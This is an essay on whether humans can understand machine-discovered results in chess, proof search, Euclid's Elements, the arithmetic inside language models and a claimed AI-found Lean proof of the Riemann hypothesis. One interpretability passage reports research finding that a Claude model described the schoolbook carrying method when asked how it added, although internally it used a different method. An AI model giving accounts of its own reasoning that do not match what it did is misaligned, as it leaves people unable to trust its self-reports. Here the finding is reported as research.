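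The correspondence may not hold in every layer of a program. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect concepts such as control of the centre in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to 50–65%.

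Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find concepts that human players lack and teach them to grandmasters. Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns a chess position into a list of numbers, which has 16,384 entries in one of the layers they used. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists, written as another list $v$ of the same length. To measure how strongly a position with list $z$ involves the concept, one multiplies each entry of $z$ by the matching entry of $v$ and adds the results to get $v\cdot z$.

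Nobody told the computer which concepts to look for. Before AlphaZero moves, it explores many possible continuations, so Schut and colleagues could compare the continuation it preferred with a worse one that it had also considered. They looked for a $v$ that satisfied

$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every step } t,$$

where $z_t^{+}$ is the list after $t$ moves of the preferred continuation and $z_t^{-}$ is the list after $t$ moves of the worse one. This would be a concept that AlphaZero's plan promotes, such as giving the pieces more freedom. For a plan that prevents something, the inequality is the other way round.

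Suppose the lists had only three entries, with $(2,5,1)$ for the preferred position and $(2,3,4)$ for the worse one. The direction $(0,1,0)$ satisfies the condition because 5 is more than 3, but so does $(0,0,-1)$, because $-1$ is more than $-4$. A single comparison leaves too many candidates, so the researchers compared positions at several depths and against several worse continuations. They also favoured directions with few non-zero entries, to leave out anything irrelevant.

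The researchers looked for advanced concepts in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. They then put the candidate concepts through two tests.

To test whether a concept could be taught, Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They collected positions that exemplified the concept and chose a version that agreed with the finished AlphaZero on fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. If the concept was useful, the student improved much more than it did when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

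To test for novelty, the researchers checked whether a concept belonged more to AlphaZero's games than to people's. They ran both sets of games through the network and worked out the main directions in which the resulting lists varied. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the directions in AlphaZero's games than from the same number of directions in human games. This removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first test, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both. These concepts are "novel" in a statistical sense, which doesn't rule out that a grandmaster has had the same idea.

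### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part, all of whom hold or have held a world championship title. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. They first solved four puzzles for each concept. Then they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

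| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

One of the puzzles illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster wanted to move his bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first put the bishop further forward, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened the shelter of Black's king. A few moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn's advance.

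A club player can follow this explanation of the move, but the concept behind it is harder to define. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear exactly what the two examples have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, and described one of the ideas as useful but "not natural".

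The study had no control group, so it is hard to know what caused the improvement. The grandmasters may have learned particular concepts, or they may only have learned to distrust the natural move and look for a strange one. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility, though they think players this strong already look for surprising moves. A control group could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the researchers made this comparison only for the computer student.

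With so few puzzles, chance may also have affected the results. The player with the lowest first score gained most and the one with the highest gained least, which could happen if luck had lowered one first score and raised the other. The new puzzles may also have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two stages at random. The experiment makes it fairly likely that grandmasters can learn something from well-chosen examples of a superhuman program's play, but it doesn't establish how much they learn, how long they remember it or whether it helps them win games.

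The puzzles came with no stated principle, so success on them is an unusual kind of understanding. In mathematics, a person who can use an idea on a new problem can normally say what the idea is. Judging from their answers, the grandmasters seem to have been able, to some extent, to apply ideas to new puzzles without grasping them.

### Perfect play without reasons

Chess endgame tables are an extreme case of correct moves without reasons. A table covers every position with certain pieces on the board, and a computer builds it backwards from checkmate. It first marks each checkmate as lost for the player whose turn it is. It then marks a position as won if any move leads to a lost position for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a won position for the opponent. The computer repeats these two steps until it can mark no more positions, and those left over are draws. Counting the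 steps also gives the number of moves each win takes.

In the 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson made such a table for king and queen against king and rook. Textbooks described this ending as a win that any master could manage. In 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne took the queen against Thompson's table in a position that he could have won in 31 moves. The rules allowed him 50, but the table used defences that the textbooks did not cover, and he failed. After studying the ending, he tried again from another position and captured the rook on the 50th move.

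The ending with two bishops against a knight proved harder. Since 1851, players had believed that the side with the knight could often draw by setting up a certain formation near a corner. A table that Thompson completed in 1983 showed that the bishops generally win, though winning can take 66 moves. The endgame expert John Roycroft spent months trying to learn the ending from the table, but only partly mastered it. The grandmaster John Nunn had more success explaining such endings. He used the tables to write books for human players that describe plans and typical positions, which is much like digesting a machine proof.

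Some endings have resisted such treatment. In 1991 Lewis Stiller found a position with a rook and a knight against two knights in which the stronger side needs 243 moves to force a winning capture. The chess writer Tim Krabbé thought that a grandmaster understood these moves no better than someone who had learned the game the day before. There may be no short description of the winning method, and so nothing more to understand. But masters have also had little reason to spend years on an ending that almost never occurs.

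### Michie's demand that programs teach

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI who took a close interest in these tables, thought that a learning program should help its users think. In 1988 he proposed three standards for such programs. A program meets the weak standard if its performance improves with data. To meet the strong standard, it must also express what it has learned in explicit symbols. To meet the *ultra-strong* standard, it must also teach this to its users so that they get better at the task.

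AlphaZero meets only the weak standard. Schut and colleagues added some teaching, but they used examples because their concepts are lists of numbers that no player could read. Stephen Muggleton, who had worked with Michie, tested the ultra-strong standard with programs that do state their rules. To meet the standard in his and his colleagues' *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), people had to do better with the machine's rule than by studying the same examples alone. The grandmaster experiment did not include this comparison.

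Muggleton and colleagues used *inductive logic programming*, in which a computer finds logical rules that account for a set of examples. From a family tree, it might learn that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of one of Y's parents. The researchers gave people examples of a relation of this kind in a made-up chemistry. People could not work out the relation from the examples, but they could apply it correctly once they had the computer's rule. The experiment is a small example of the gap between finding a result and understanding it.

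A computer often invents an intermediate concept to shorten its rules and gives it a label like `p1`. In another experiment, how well people understood the rules depended on both their complexity and whether they contained such anonymous symbols. A rule that uses `p1` may be logically identical to one that uses "parent", but the reader has to work out what `p1` means.

Explanations can also make people play worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2021), Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses, with territories on islands in place of squares. Some people only practised, while others also received rules that a computer had learned. Those who received rules played significantly better than those who only practised if the rules were simple enough, but significantly worse if the rules were too complex.

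Ordinary noughts and crosses shows how quickly such rules grow. To win in two moves, a player can make a mark that threatens two lines at once, because the opponent can block only one. To win in three, the player needs a move that allows a double threat next turn, whatever the opponent replies. The second rule contains the first, which the player has to apply to each possible reply. Someone who tries this before fully learning the rule may play worse than someone who uses their own rough method.

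Ai and colleagues proposed that an explanation helps only within a *cognitive window*. The rule must be simple enough for people to understand, and using it must take less mental work than the method they would use anyway. The window is narrow for beginners in an hour-long experiment, but learning in stages can probably widen it. In a later study, *Explanatory Machine Learning for Sequential Human Teaching* (2023), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues taught novices to put objects in order. Novices understood more when the tasks grew gradually harder. Some also rediscovered divide and conquer, which means splitting a problem into smaller ones and combining the answers. Many of the fastest sorting algorithms use this strategy.

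## Do machines reach mathematical results through the concepts people use?

A machine's proof includes every step, unlike a chess program's move. But the proof can be complete without containing anything a person would call an idea, and machines may rely on ideas less than people do.

*On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2026) gives a reason to expect machines to rely less on concepts than people do. The essay treats finding a proof as a search. If a proof has ten steps and there are a hundred options at each, there are $100^{10}=10^{20}$ paths, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 3,000 years. The essay uses "concept" to mean anything that reshapes the search, ideally so that the solver needs far fewer attempts. People calculate slowly and can hold only a few items in mind, so they benefit from developing concepts until only a short search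 remains. A machine that calculates quickly can stop developing concepts earlier and search through the rest.

### The same fact with and without a concept

Asvin G. illustrates this with the puzzle of whether dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. A four-by-four board is small enough to check by hand. It has fourteen squares left, so covering them would take seven dominoes.

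```
 x   1   2   3
 4   5   6   7
 8   9  10  11
12  13  14   x
```

Square 1 has to share a domino with 2 or with 5.

- If it goes with 2, then 3 must go with 7, 11 with 10, 6 with 5, 4 with 8, and 9 with 13. Square 12 now has no free neighbour.
- If it goes with 5, then 4 must go with 8, 12 with 13, and 14 with 10. Square 9 now has no free neighbour.

So no covering exists. The proof is complete, but it gives no information about a board of any other size.

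The other proof starts by colouring the squares alternately black and white. Opposite corners have the same colour, so without them the board has eight squares of one colour and six of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so seven dominoes would cover seven of each. The same argument works on an ordinary chessboard, where the numbers are 32 and 30, and for any two missing squares of the same colour.

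Searching by cases soon takes a lot of computation. Many programs for such problems use resolution, a simple rule for combining either-or statements. *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) explains that any resolution proof for this puzzle must grow exponentially with the size of the board. *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) reports that for a 20-by-20 board, one solver's proof contains more than 65 million either-or statements. The proofs become compact if they may also introduce new definitions. The researchers used definitions to track a count's remainder on division by 3, column by column across the board. They supplied this idea themselves, so the result isn't evidence that a solver can invent concepts.

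Computation can only partly replace concepts. When the search grows exponentially, a faster machine gets only slightly further before it too needs a concept. Machines can therefore solve some problems with fewer concepts than people need, but they can't solve every problem without concepts.

### Concepts built on concepts

The colouring argument uses one new idea, while research mathematics builds many layers of ideas on top of each other. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compression is all you need* that this layering distinguishes human mathematics from the far larger collection of all valid deductions. In Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean, they found that the length of a definition as people write it stays about the same, however many layers of definitions lie beneath it. But if one replaces every term by its own definition, down to the basic symbols,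 the length grows exponentially with the number of layers. For example, if every definition used ten terms from the layer below, a statement with six layers beneath it would expand to a million symbols.

Ordinary numerals are an early example. In the basic axioms of arithmetic, one writes a number by repeatedly applying "the next number after" to zero, so writing a million takes about a million symbols, compared with seven in decimal notation.

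*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) presents evidence that most of formal mathematics can't be condensed in this way. If so, people have worked mainly in the part that suits their limited memory, and a machine could work outside it.

### Concepts with and without names

Asvin G. distinguishes two kinds of concept. An *implicit* concept changes which options a solver tries first. Examples are AlphaGo's trained estimate of which moves are promising and a chess player's feeling that a position is dangerous. An *explicit* concept adds a new kind of step. People in Königsberg wondered whether they could take a walk that crossed each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. Trying routes taught them little, but Leonhard Euler introduced a new step, which was to count the bridges at each piece of land. Each time walkers pass through a piece of land, they use two of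 its bridges, so only the start and the end of the walk can have an odd number. All four pieces of land had an odd number, so there was no such walk.

Euler's idea is now called the *degree* of a point in a network, and anyone can learn it and combine it with other ideas. People can't learn an implicit concept this way, even if it works very well inside one neural network. Training by reward, now the usual way to improve AI systems' reasoning, builds up implicit concepts.

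Asvin G. thought that hard mathematical problems regularly require new explicit concepts, and that AI systems could not yet invent one while working on a problem. Machines have since proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. So either machines can now invent such concepts, or hard problems require fewer new ones than Asvin G. thought. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture supports the second explanation, at least in that case, because most of what it used was already in the literature.

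### Euclid's theorems, proved again

If machines put less effort into concepts, their proofs should rely less on results that people have built up. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* tested a similar idea with the 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. The researchers used three language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Opus proved the whole set three times and the other two models once each, for five runs in total. For each proposition, the model received the statement without Euclid's proof, along with a list of everything it could cite: Euclid's definitions, postulates (axioms of geometry), "common notions" (general axioms, such as that the whole is greater than the part) and all earlier propositions. The model had to list everything it used, and the researchers compared these lists with the references in Thomas Heath's English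 translation.

The overlap between two proofs is the number of items that both cite divided by the number that at least one cites. If one proof cites A, B and C, and another cites B, C, D and E, they share two items out of five, an overlap of 0.4. The average overlap was about 0.37 between an Opus proof and the human one, and about 0.68 between two Opus proofs of the same proposition. The second figure compares a model with itself, and a person who proved the same theorem three times would probably be consistent too. But proofs by different models also generally overlapped more with each other than with the human text.

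An AI judge then compared the arguments themselves, and two people with mathematical training checked the errors it reported and a sample of its other verdicts.

| | Human text | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations in all proofs | 1,889 | about 3,575 | over 4,900 | over 4,900 |
| Share going to definitions and axioms | 13% | about 40% | 40% | 48% |
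| Average length in words | 314 | 568 | 702 | 375 |
| Proofs by a different route | – | 27% | 7% | 35% |

Most Opus proofs (68%) followed the same path as the human proof in more or less detail, and 5% cited exactly the same items. The researchers call the AI style "building from the ground up". Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions made almost no difference to this style.

In one case, Proposition 18 of Book V, the two lists have nothing in common. The proposition is that if $a:b=c:d$, then $(a+b):b=(c+d):d$. For instance, $2:1=6:3$, so $3:1=9:3$. Euclid argues by contradiction from three earlier theorems. The AI proof instead uses his definition of equal ratios. Under that definition, $a:b=c:d$ means that for all whole numbers $m$ and $n$, comparing $ma$ with $nb$ gives the same result (greater, equal or less) as comparing $mc$ with $nd$.

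A direct proof from this definition is short. We have to show that comparing $m(a+b)$ with $nb$ gives the same result as comparing $m(c+d)$ with $nd$. If $n$ is greater than $m$, subtract $mb$ from both sides of the first comparison, which leaves $ma$ against $(n-m)b$. By assumption, this gives the same result as $mc$ against $(n-m)d$, and adding $md$ to both sides produces the second comparison. If $n$ is not greater than $m$, the left side is greater in both comparisons. This proof is arguably easier to grasp than Euclid's, which assumes without proof that a certain fourth magnitude exists. So a proof that works directly from the definition needn't be worse for a human reader.

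Proofs by a different route were more common for harder propositions. Across the Opus runs, their share rose from 10% for the propositions with the shortest human proofs to 69% for those with the longest. GPT-6 Astra showed a similar pattern, while Fable 5.1 produced too few such proofs to tell. A longer proof has more steps at which another proof can differ, so some increase was likely even if machines and people thought alike.

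### What the citations leave open

The gap between 13% and 40% probably exaggerates the difference in reasoning, because the models had to list every definition and axiom they used, while the human text often leaves them unstated. Differences in citing earlier theorems are better evidence, and the AI proofs reached further back there too. But when an AI proof took a different route, the human proof indirectly depended on about 47% of the items that only the AI proof cited. In these cases, the AI had often used the same foundations directly, without the theorem that people had built on them.

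The study also used only one human text for comparison. If another geometer had proved all 465 propositions independently, the overlap with Heath's text might also have been 0.37. The models have very likely seen the *Elements* in training, since it is among the most widely copied books in mathematics. Fable 5.1 may have stayed close to Euclid's proofs because it had memorized them better.

Fable's proofs were closer to the human routes than Opus's, and GPT-6 Astra's were further from them, though neither of these newer models made any errors. These results therefore give no sign that models' proofs become steadily less human as the models become more capable. Differences in training seem to matter more.

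A list of citations also can't show whether a model invented a helpful concept of its own, because the list records only which of Euclid's definitions and results a proof uses. The study shows how machines use human concepts, but not what concepts they would develop without them.

### How networks add

A model could write a proof in human terms but have found it by other means. Researchers have looked inside models to see how they reach answers, mostly in arithmetic, because the right answers are known.

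One of the clearest cases is a small network that learned addition with remainders, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, so the answer is 2. Nobody programmed this method, but it uses sines and cosines in a way mathematicians know from Fourier analysis, the study of repeating waves.

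In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found something similar in three mid-sized language models. These models represent numbers along a helix, a curve shaped like a spring. A number's position around the coil can encode information such as its last digit, while its position along the length of the spring encodes its size. To add two numbers, the models combine their positions to get the position of the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark altered these representations to confirm that the models used them.

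According to *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, researchers have also found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found that models decide whether to carry by looking only one digit ahead. Models usually write numbers from left to right, so in 147 + 255 a model has to write the hundreds digit first. The tens digits add up to 9, so whether they carry depends on the units, which are two digits ahead. The shortcut works fairly well for sums of two numbers but fails for sums of more than two, where carrying is more complicated.

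Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compared how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 with how it explained its method. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out that it ended in 5. Together these give 95, as long as the estimate is off by less than five. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method people learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9, write 5 and carry the 1.

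Anthropic suggests that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but no text showed it how to add inside a network, so it developed its own method. People can understand that method and learn it in a minute. But because the model's explanation doesn't match its method, people can't find out how a model reached a result just by asking it. They can still judge the explanation as mathematics, since carrying the 1 is a correct way to get 95 whether or not the model did it.

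### Steps that a model doesn't write down

Adding two numbers is more automatic than proving a theorem. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Anthropic's researchers studied multi-step reasoning. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they found the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to use that word later. They could then list the words whose patterns were active at a given moment, even if the model never wrote them.

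When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out $(4+17)\times2+7$ without writing any steps, the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 ranked highest one after another, in the order a person would calculate them. Experiments that changed the activity at different depths of the network confirmed that the model used these steps in that order.

In another test, a model had to complete a sentence about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" became active, and when the researchers replaced it with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The same replacement method often failed with number words. Perhaps the models handle small numbers somewhere else or represent a number differently from its name.

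Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that nameable patterns never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in a model's internal activity, but that the model relied on them heavily. When the researchers removed the most active ones, performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero, though the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts. Because mathematical reasoning has many steps, this is some evidence that machines reach mathematical results through concepts people use. However, the three-step sums in the study are much simpler than a research proof, and the method can find only concepts that have words.

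*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) generalizes this objection. Most research on the inside of models starts from a human category, such as truth or sentiment, and looks for it in the network. This method finds human concepts efficiently but is poorly suited to finding any others. The paper proposes also looking for distinctions that a model uses but no person has a concept for. Researchers could locate such a distinction, switch it on and off, and measure the effects without being able to state what it means.

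Pierucci and colleagues use an argument from set theory to support the possibility that a trained model uses properties that have no description. There are only as many finite descriptions as there are whole numbers, but an idealised network whose activity can vary continuously has far more possible properties, so most of them have no description. The same is true of the possible properties of the weather or a human brain, so the argument gives little reason to think that a trained model uses any of the indescribable ones. They accept that whether it does is an open empirical question.

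### Did the models inherit human concepts?

Language models learn from textbooks, papers and Lean libraries that people wrote. They may use human concepts simply because they copied them. If so, the similarities found so far are weak evidence that machines will always reason in ways people can follow, since later systems may rely less on human texts.

The addition experiments show that a model can inherit an explanation from human texts without inheriting the method it describes. The model learned to repeat the common explanation of carrying the 1, but it used a different method when it added.

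Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, studied inheritance more directly. In every language model they examined, the representations of the numbers from 0 to 999 contained patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Such patterns don't prove that a model has the concept of an even number or a last digit. They also appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people favour round numbers. The pattern that repeats every 10 numbers was stronger in an older type of network than in a modern one, yet the researchers could not read the last digit from the older network's representations any better than by guessing.

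They then trained networks only on sums, with no human prose. The networks received long numbers in blocks of three digits. Adding two blocks can give more than 999, as in $700+450=1150$. The network then has to carry 1 and write 150, which is the remainder when 1150 is divided by 1,000. With sums of up to nine digits, the networks reliably learned representations from which one can read whether a number is even and what its last digit is. When every number and answer fitted into one block, the networks didn't need remainders, and what they learned varied with the training method and even with the random starting point.

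How the networks organised numbers also depended on the number base. Those trained on sums in base 15 organised numbers by their remainders when divided by 3, 5 and 15, while those trained in base 16 showed no such organisation.

These networks had no human explanations to copy, so they must have developed remainders because the task required them. This supports the optimist, since it suggests that some concepts belong to the subject and that any capable learner will find them. AlphaZero is further evidence, since it developed counterparts of many human chess concepts without seeing a human game. But which remainders the networks developed depended on the notation, which people had chosen, so removing human prose from the training data doesn't remove all human influence.

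### Mathematics without human texts

A proper test would need a system that learned advanced mathematics from bare axioms and could make its own definitions. It could not start from Mathlib, because Mathlib's definitions are human concepts. Researchers could then compare the system's definitions with ours. If it arrived at prime numbers, groups and continuous functions, these concepts would seem to be part of mathematics itself, and people could expect to share many of the ideas behind later machine results. If it found short definitions that were new to people, mathematicians would have new concepts to learn, though they might not be able to learn them. The worst result for human understanding would be a system that proved many theorems with hardly any definitions, because its proofs might contain no ideas for people to grasp.

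Researchers could also vary how much computation the system has. If Asvin G. is right about the trade-off, a system with less computation should invent more concepts, and its proofs should be easier for people to understand.

Somebody would still have to decide which theorems the system should try to prove. If people chose the ones that interest them, they would probably favour problems that suit the concepts they already have.

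## Has anyone understood the machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. He had found the proof with the company's AI system Claude, and he released it as computer code with only a four-page note. By early December, people had checked the proof thoroughly and could explain its plan, but there was no clear evidence that anyone had followed every step.

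### What the hypothesis states

The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, introduces as an endless sum:

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots$$

At $s=2$, for example, the total is $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.645. Euler discovered that a product with one factor for each prime has the same value:

$$\zeta(s)=\frac{1}{1-2^{-s}}\times\frac{1}{1-3^{-s}}\times\frac{1}{1-5^{-s}}\times\cdots$$

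The sum and the product are equal because each whole number can be built from primes in only one way. The factor for each prime can be written as a sum with one term for each power of that prime (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on for the prime 2). Multiplying all these sums together gives exactly one term for each whole number. The zeta function therefore carries information about the primes.

The sum is finite only when $s$ is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to every complex number except 1. A complex number has the form $\sigma+it$, where $\sigma$ is its real part. The extended function equals zero at $-2$, $-4$, $-6$ and so on, and at infinitely many points with real parts between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that all these other zeros have real part ½, which puts them on one vertical line, the *critical line*. Alpöge's proof also covers the generalized hypothesis,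 which is the same claim about Dirichlet *L*-functions. These are similar sums whose coefficients follow a repeating pattern, such as $1-1/3^s+1/5^s-1/7^s+\cdots$.

Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that people care where the zeros are because the hypothesis gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. Each zero adds a wave to the error, and when one counts primes up to $y$, the wave's height grows like $y^{\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the zero's real part. If $y$ is a trillion, zeros on the critical line produce waves on the scale of a million, while a zero with real part ¾ would produce one on the scale of a billion.

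### What Alpöge released

The proof consisted of 175,187 Lean files. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (Takamatsu, Murakami et al., 2026) counted 17,374,215 lines in them. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a website that maps the files, two of them contain the whole claim. One defines the statements, and the other proves them by citing theorems from the remaining 175,185.

Alpöge did not fully understand the proof when he released it. He had steered the work towards combining two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, but McBurnett quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Most of the proof is about automorphic forms, which are functions with a great deal of symmetry, and he says he has little mastery of those on higher-rank groups. He also warned that parts of his description only paraphrased Claude's summary.

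Claude had also written a prose version, but Alpöge thought it unreadable and held it back. Its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than ½ must be either larger or smaller than ½. Alpöge said that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

### How people checked the proof

Torres lists four questions to ask about any such proof, which Kevin Buzzard had posted about a week before the release. Does the Lean statement mean the same as the hypothesis in ordinary mathematical language? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement and not some other one? Does it depend on a kernel bug? The Lean community answered all four within a day, and Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes its announcement of "full confidence"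 in the proof.

The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Every file compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted all the files, as did a second, independently written kernel, which checked 1,484,729 definitions and theorems. Andrew Sutherland at MIT and Elliot Arledge ran further checks, and people also checked the proof with the formally verified checker that Breitner had just finished.

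A second proof appeared on the same day. Mathematicians could read it, unlike the machine proof they trusted, but it turned out to be flawed. Alessandro Masullo had written its 940 pages without AI, in ordinary mathematical prose. Readers using AI models reported problems within hours. McBurnett describes how about ninety people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

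### From a bound on primes to the critical line

Bartosz Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) is an online atlas that links the steps of the argument to the Lean code. It divides the route into three steps:

1. A certain sum over the primes never exceeds its expected value by much.
2. The zeta function therefore has no zeros with real part greater than ½.
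3. By symmetry, the remaining zeros lie on the critical line.

The symmetry has been known since Riemann. If the zeta function has a zero with real part 0.3, it also has one with real part 0.7. Once we know that no zero has real part greater than ½, none can have real part between 0 and ½ either.

To see what kind of sum the proof uses, let $\Lambda(n)$ be the natural logarithm of $p$ if $n$ is a power of the prime $p$, and zero otherwise. For each $n$ up to $y$, multiply $\Lambda(n)$ by $y/n-1$, then add the results. When $y=10$, only 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 contribute, and the sum is about 9.11. The expected value is

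$$y\log y-(1+\gamma)y+\log 2\pi,$$

where $\gamma$ is about 0.577. For $y=10$ this gives 9.09, so the gap is about 0.02. Naskręcki's atlas plots the gap for $y$ up to ten million. The Riemann hypothesis keeps it within about $0.046\sqrt{y}$ in either direction, which is 0.15 for $y=10$.

Alpöge's proof shows that sums of this kind don't exceed their expected value by much more than $\sqrt{y}$. It doesn't need to show that they never fall far below it.

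One direction is enough because waves go up as well as down. Suppose the zeta function had a zero at $\sigma+it$ with $\sigma$ greater than ½. Its wave would eventually rise past the limit, unless the waves from other zeros cancelled it every time it rose. An argument that goes back to Edmund Landau rules this out. Let $h(y)$ be the distance between the sum and its upper limit. It is never negative once $y$ is large, and small values of $y$ don't matter here. Now consider

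$$F(s)=\int_1^\infty h(y)\,y^{-s-1}\,dy.$$

If $s$ is the real number $\sigma$, all the contributions to $F$ are positive. If $s$ is $\sigma+it$, they have the same sizes but point in different directions in the complex plane, so they partly cancel, and $F$ can't be larger there than at $\sigma$. But a zero at $\sigma+it$ would make $F$ infinite there, so $F$ would have to be infinite at $\sigma$ as well. This could happen only if the zeta function were zero at $\sigma$, and mathematicians have long known that it has no zeros on the real line between ½ and 1.

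The actual proof is slightly more complicated, because it counts only primes that stay prime in a larger number system. In the Gaussian integers, for example, 3 stays prime but 5 factors as $(2+i)(2-i)$. Restricting the sum brings in the zeros of a companion function, and one of those might cancel the zero that the argument is meant to exclude. The proof avoids this by using a number system whose companion function has no zeros in the relevant region.

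Anyone who has taken a course in complex analysis could learn this half of the proof. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short version and shows that it is enough to know the bound at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on). Her paper of 2 December does not cover the hard half, which is deriving the bound.

### Where the bound comes from

The bound resembles a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 to count the solutions of equations in finite number systems. A polynomial of degree $k$ has at most $k$ roots, counting repeats. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a root repeated $m$ times at every solution of his equation. If there are $N$ solutions, then $mN\le k$, so $N$ is at most $k/m$.

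Alpöge calls his proof a descendant of Stepanov's. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root, so the proof creates one with *theta lifts*, operations that turn one kind of automorphic form into another. It applies about $\sqrt{x}$ of them in a row, where $x$ is the size of the numbers in the sum. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting a chain this long, which he found astonishing.

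The clearest place to see what the chain achieves is Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Liu takes a large family of automorphic forms and estimates a determinant, which measures the volume they span in the same way that a two-by-two determinant measures an area. Let $R$ be the amount by which the prime sum exceeds its expected value, in suitable units, and let $m$ be the number of lifts in the chain. If we treat two nearly equal dimensions as equal, the upper estimate for the logarithm of the determinant, divided by the dimension, is

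$$A-mR+L,$$

and the lower estimate is

$$A-3L-2I.$$

$A$ is a quantity common to both, while $L$ and $I$ are errors. The lower estimate depends on a generalization of a simple fact, that a whole number other than zero has size at least 1. Since the lower estimate can't be greater than the upper one,

$$A-3L-2I\le A-mR+L,\qquad\text{so}\qquad R\le\frac{4L+2I}{m}.$$

The common quantity $A$ has disappeared, and dividing by $m$ has made the limit on $R$ much smaller. When $x$ is a trillion, the chain has $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ lifts, so $R$ is less than a millionth of the combined errors. The square root enters the proof through this division by $m$, which is the same as in Stepanov's method.

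People can therefore state a main idea for the hard half as well. But that idea is far from enough to rebuild the proof, because someone still has to show that the lifts behave as required and that the errors are small enough. In Liu's paper, the analytic conclusion takes about seven pages, the five parts before it take 600, and the appendices supporting those parts take another 60.

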